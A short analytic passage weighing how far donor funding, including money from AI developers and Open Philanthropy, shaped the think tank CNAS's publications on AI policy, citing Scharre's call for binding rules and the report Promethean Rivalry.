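CNAS's publications give partial evidence of how much donors influenced its work. In March 2024, while CNAS was receiving money from several large AI developers, Scharre asked for rules that would bind them. *Promethean Rivalry*, which CNAS lists among the publications of the Open Philanthropy project, advised Washington to talk less about AI catastrophe. Both positions are hard to explain if donors dictated CNAS's conclusions. They are weaker evidence about whether donors influenced its choice of subject, because Open Philanthropy's money paid for researchers to spend years on advanced AI whether or not they came to share its fears.
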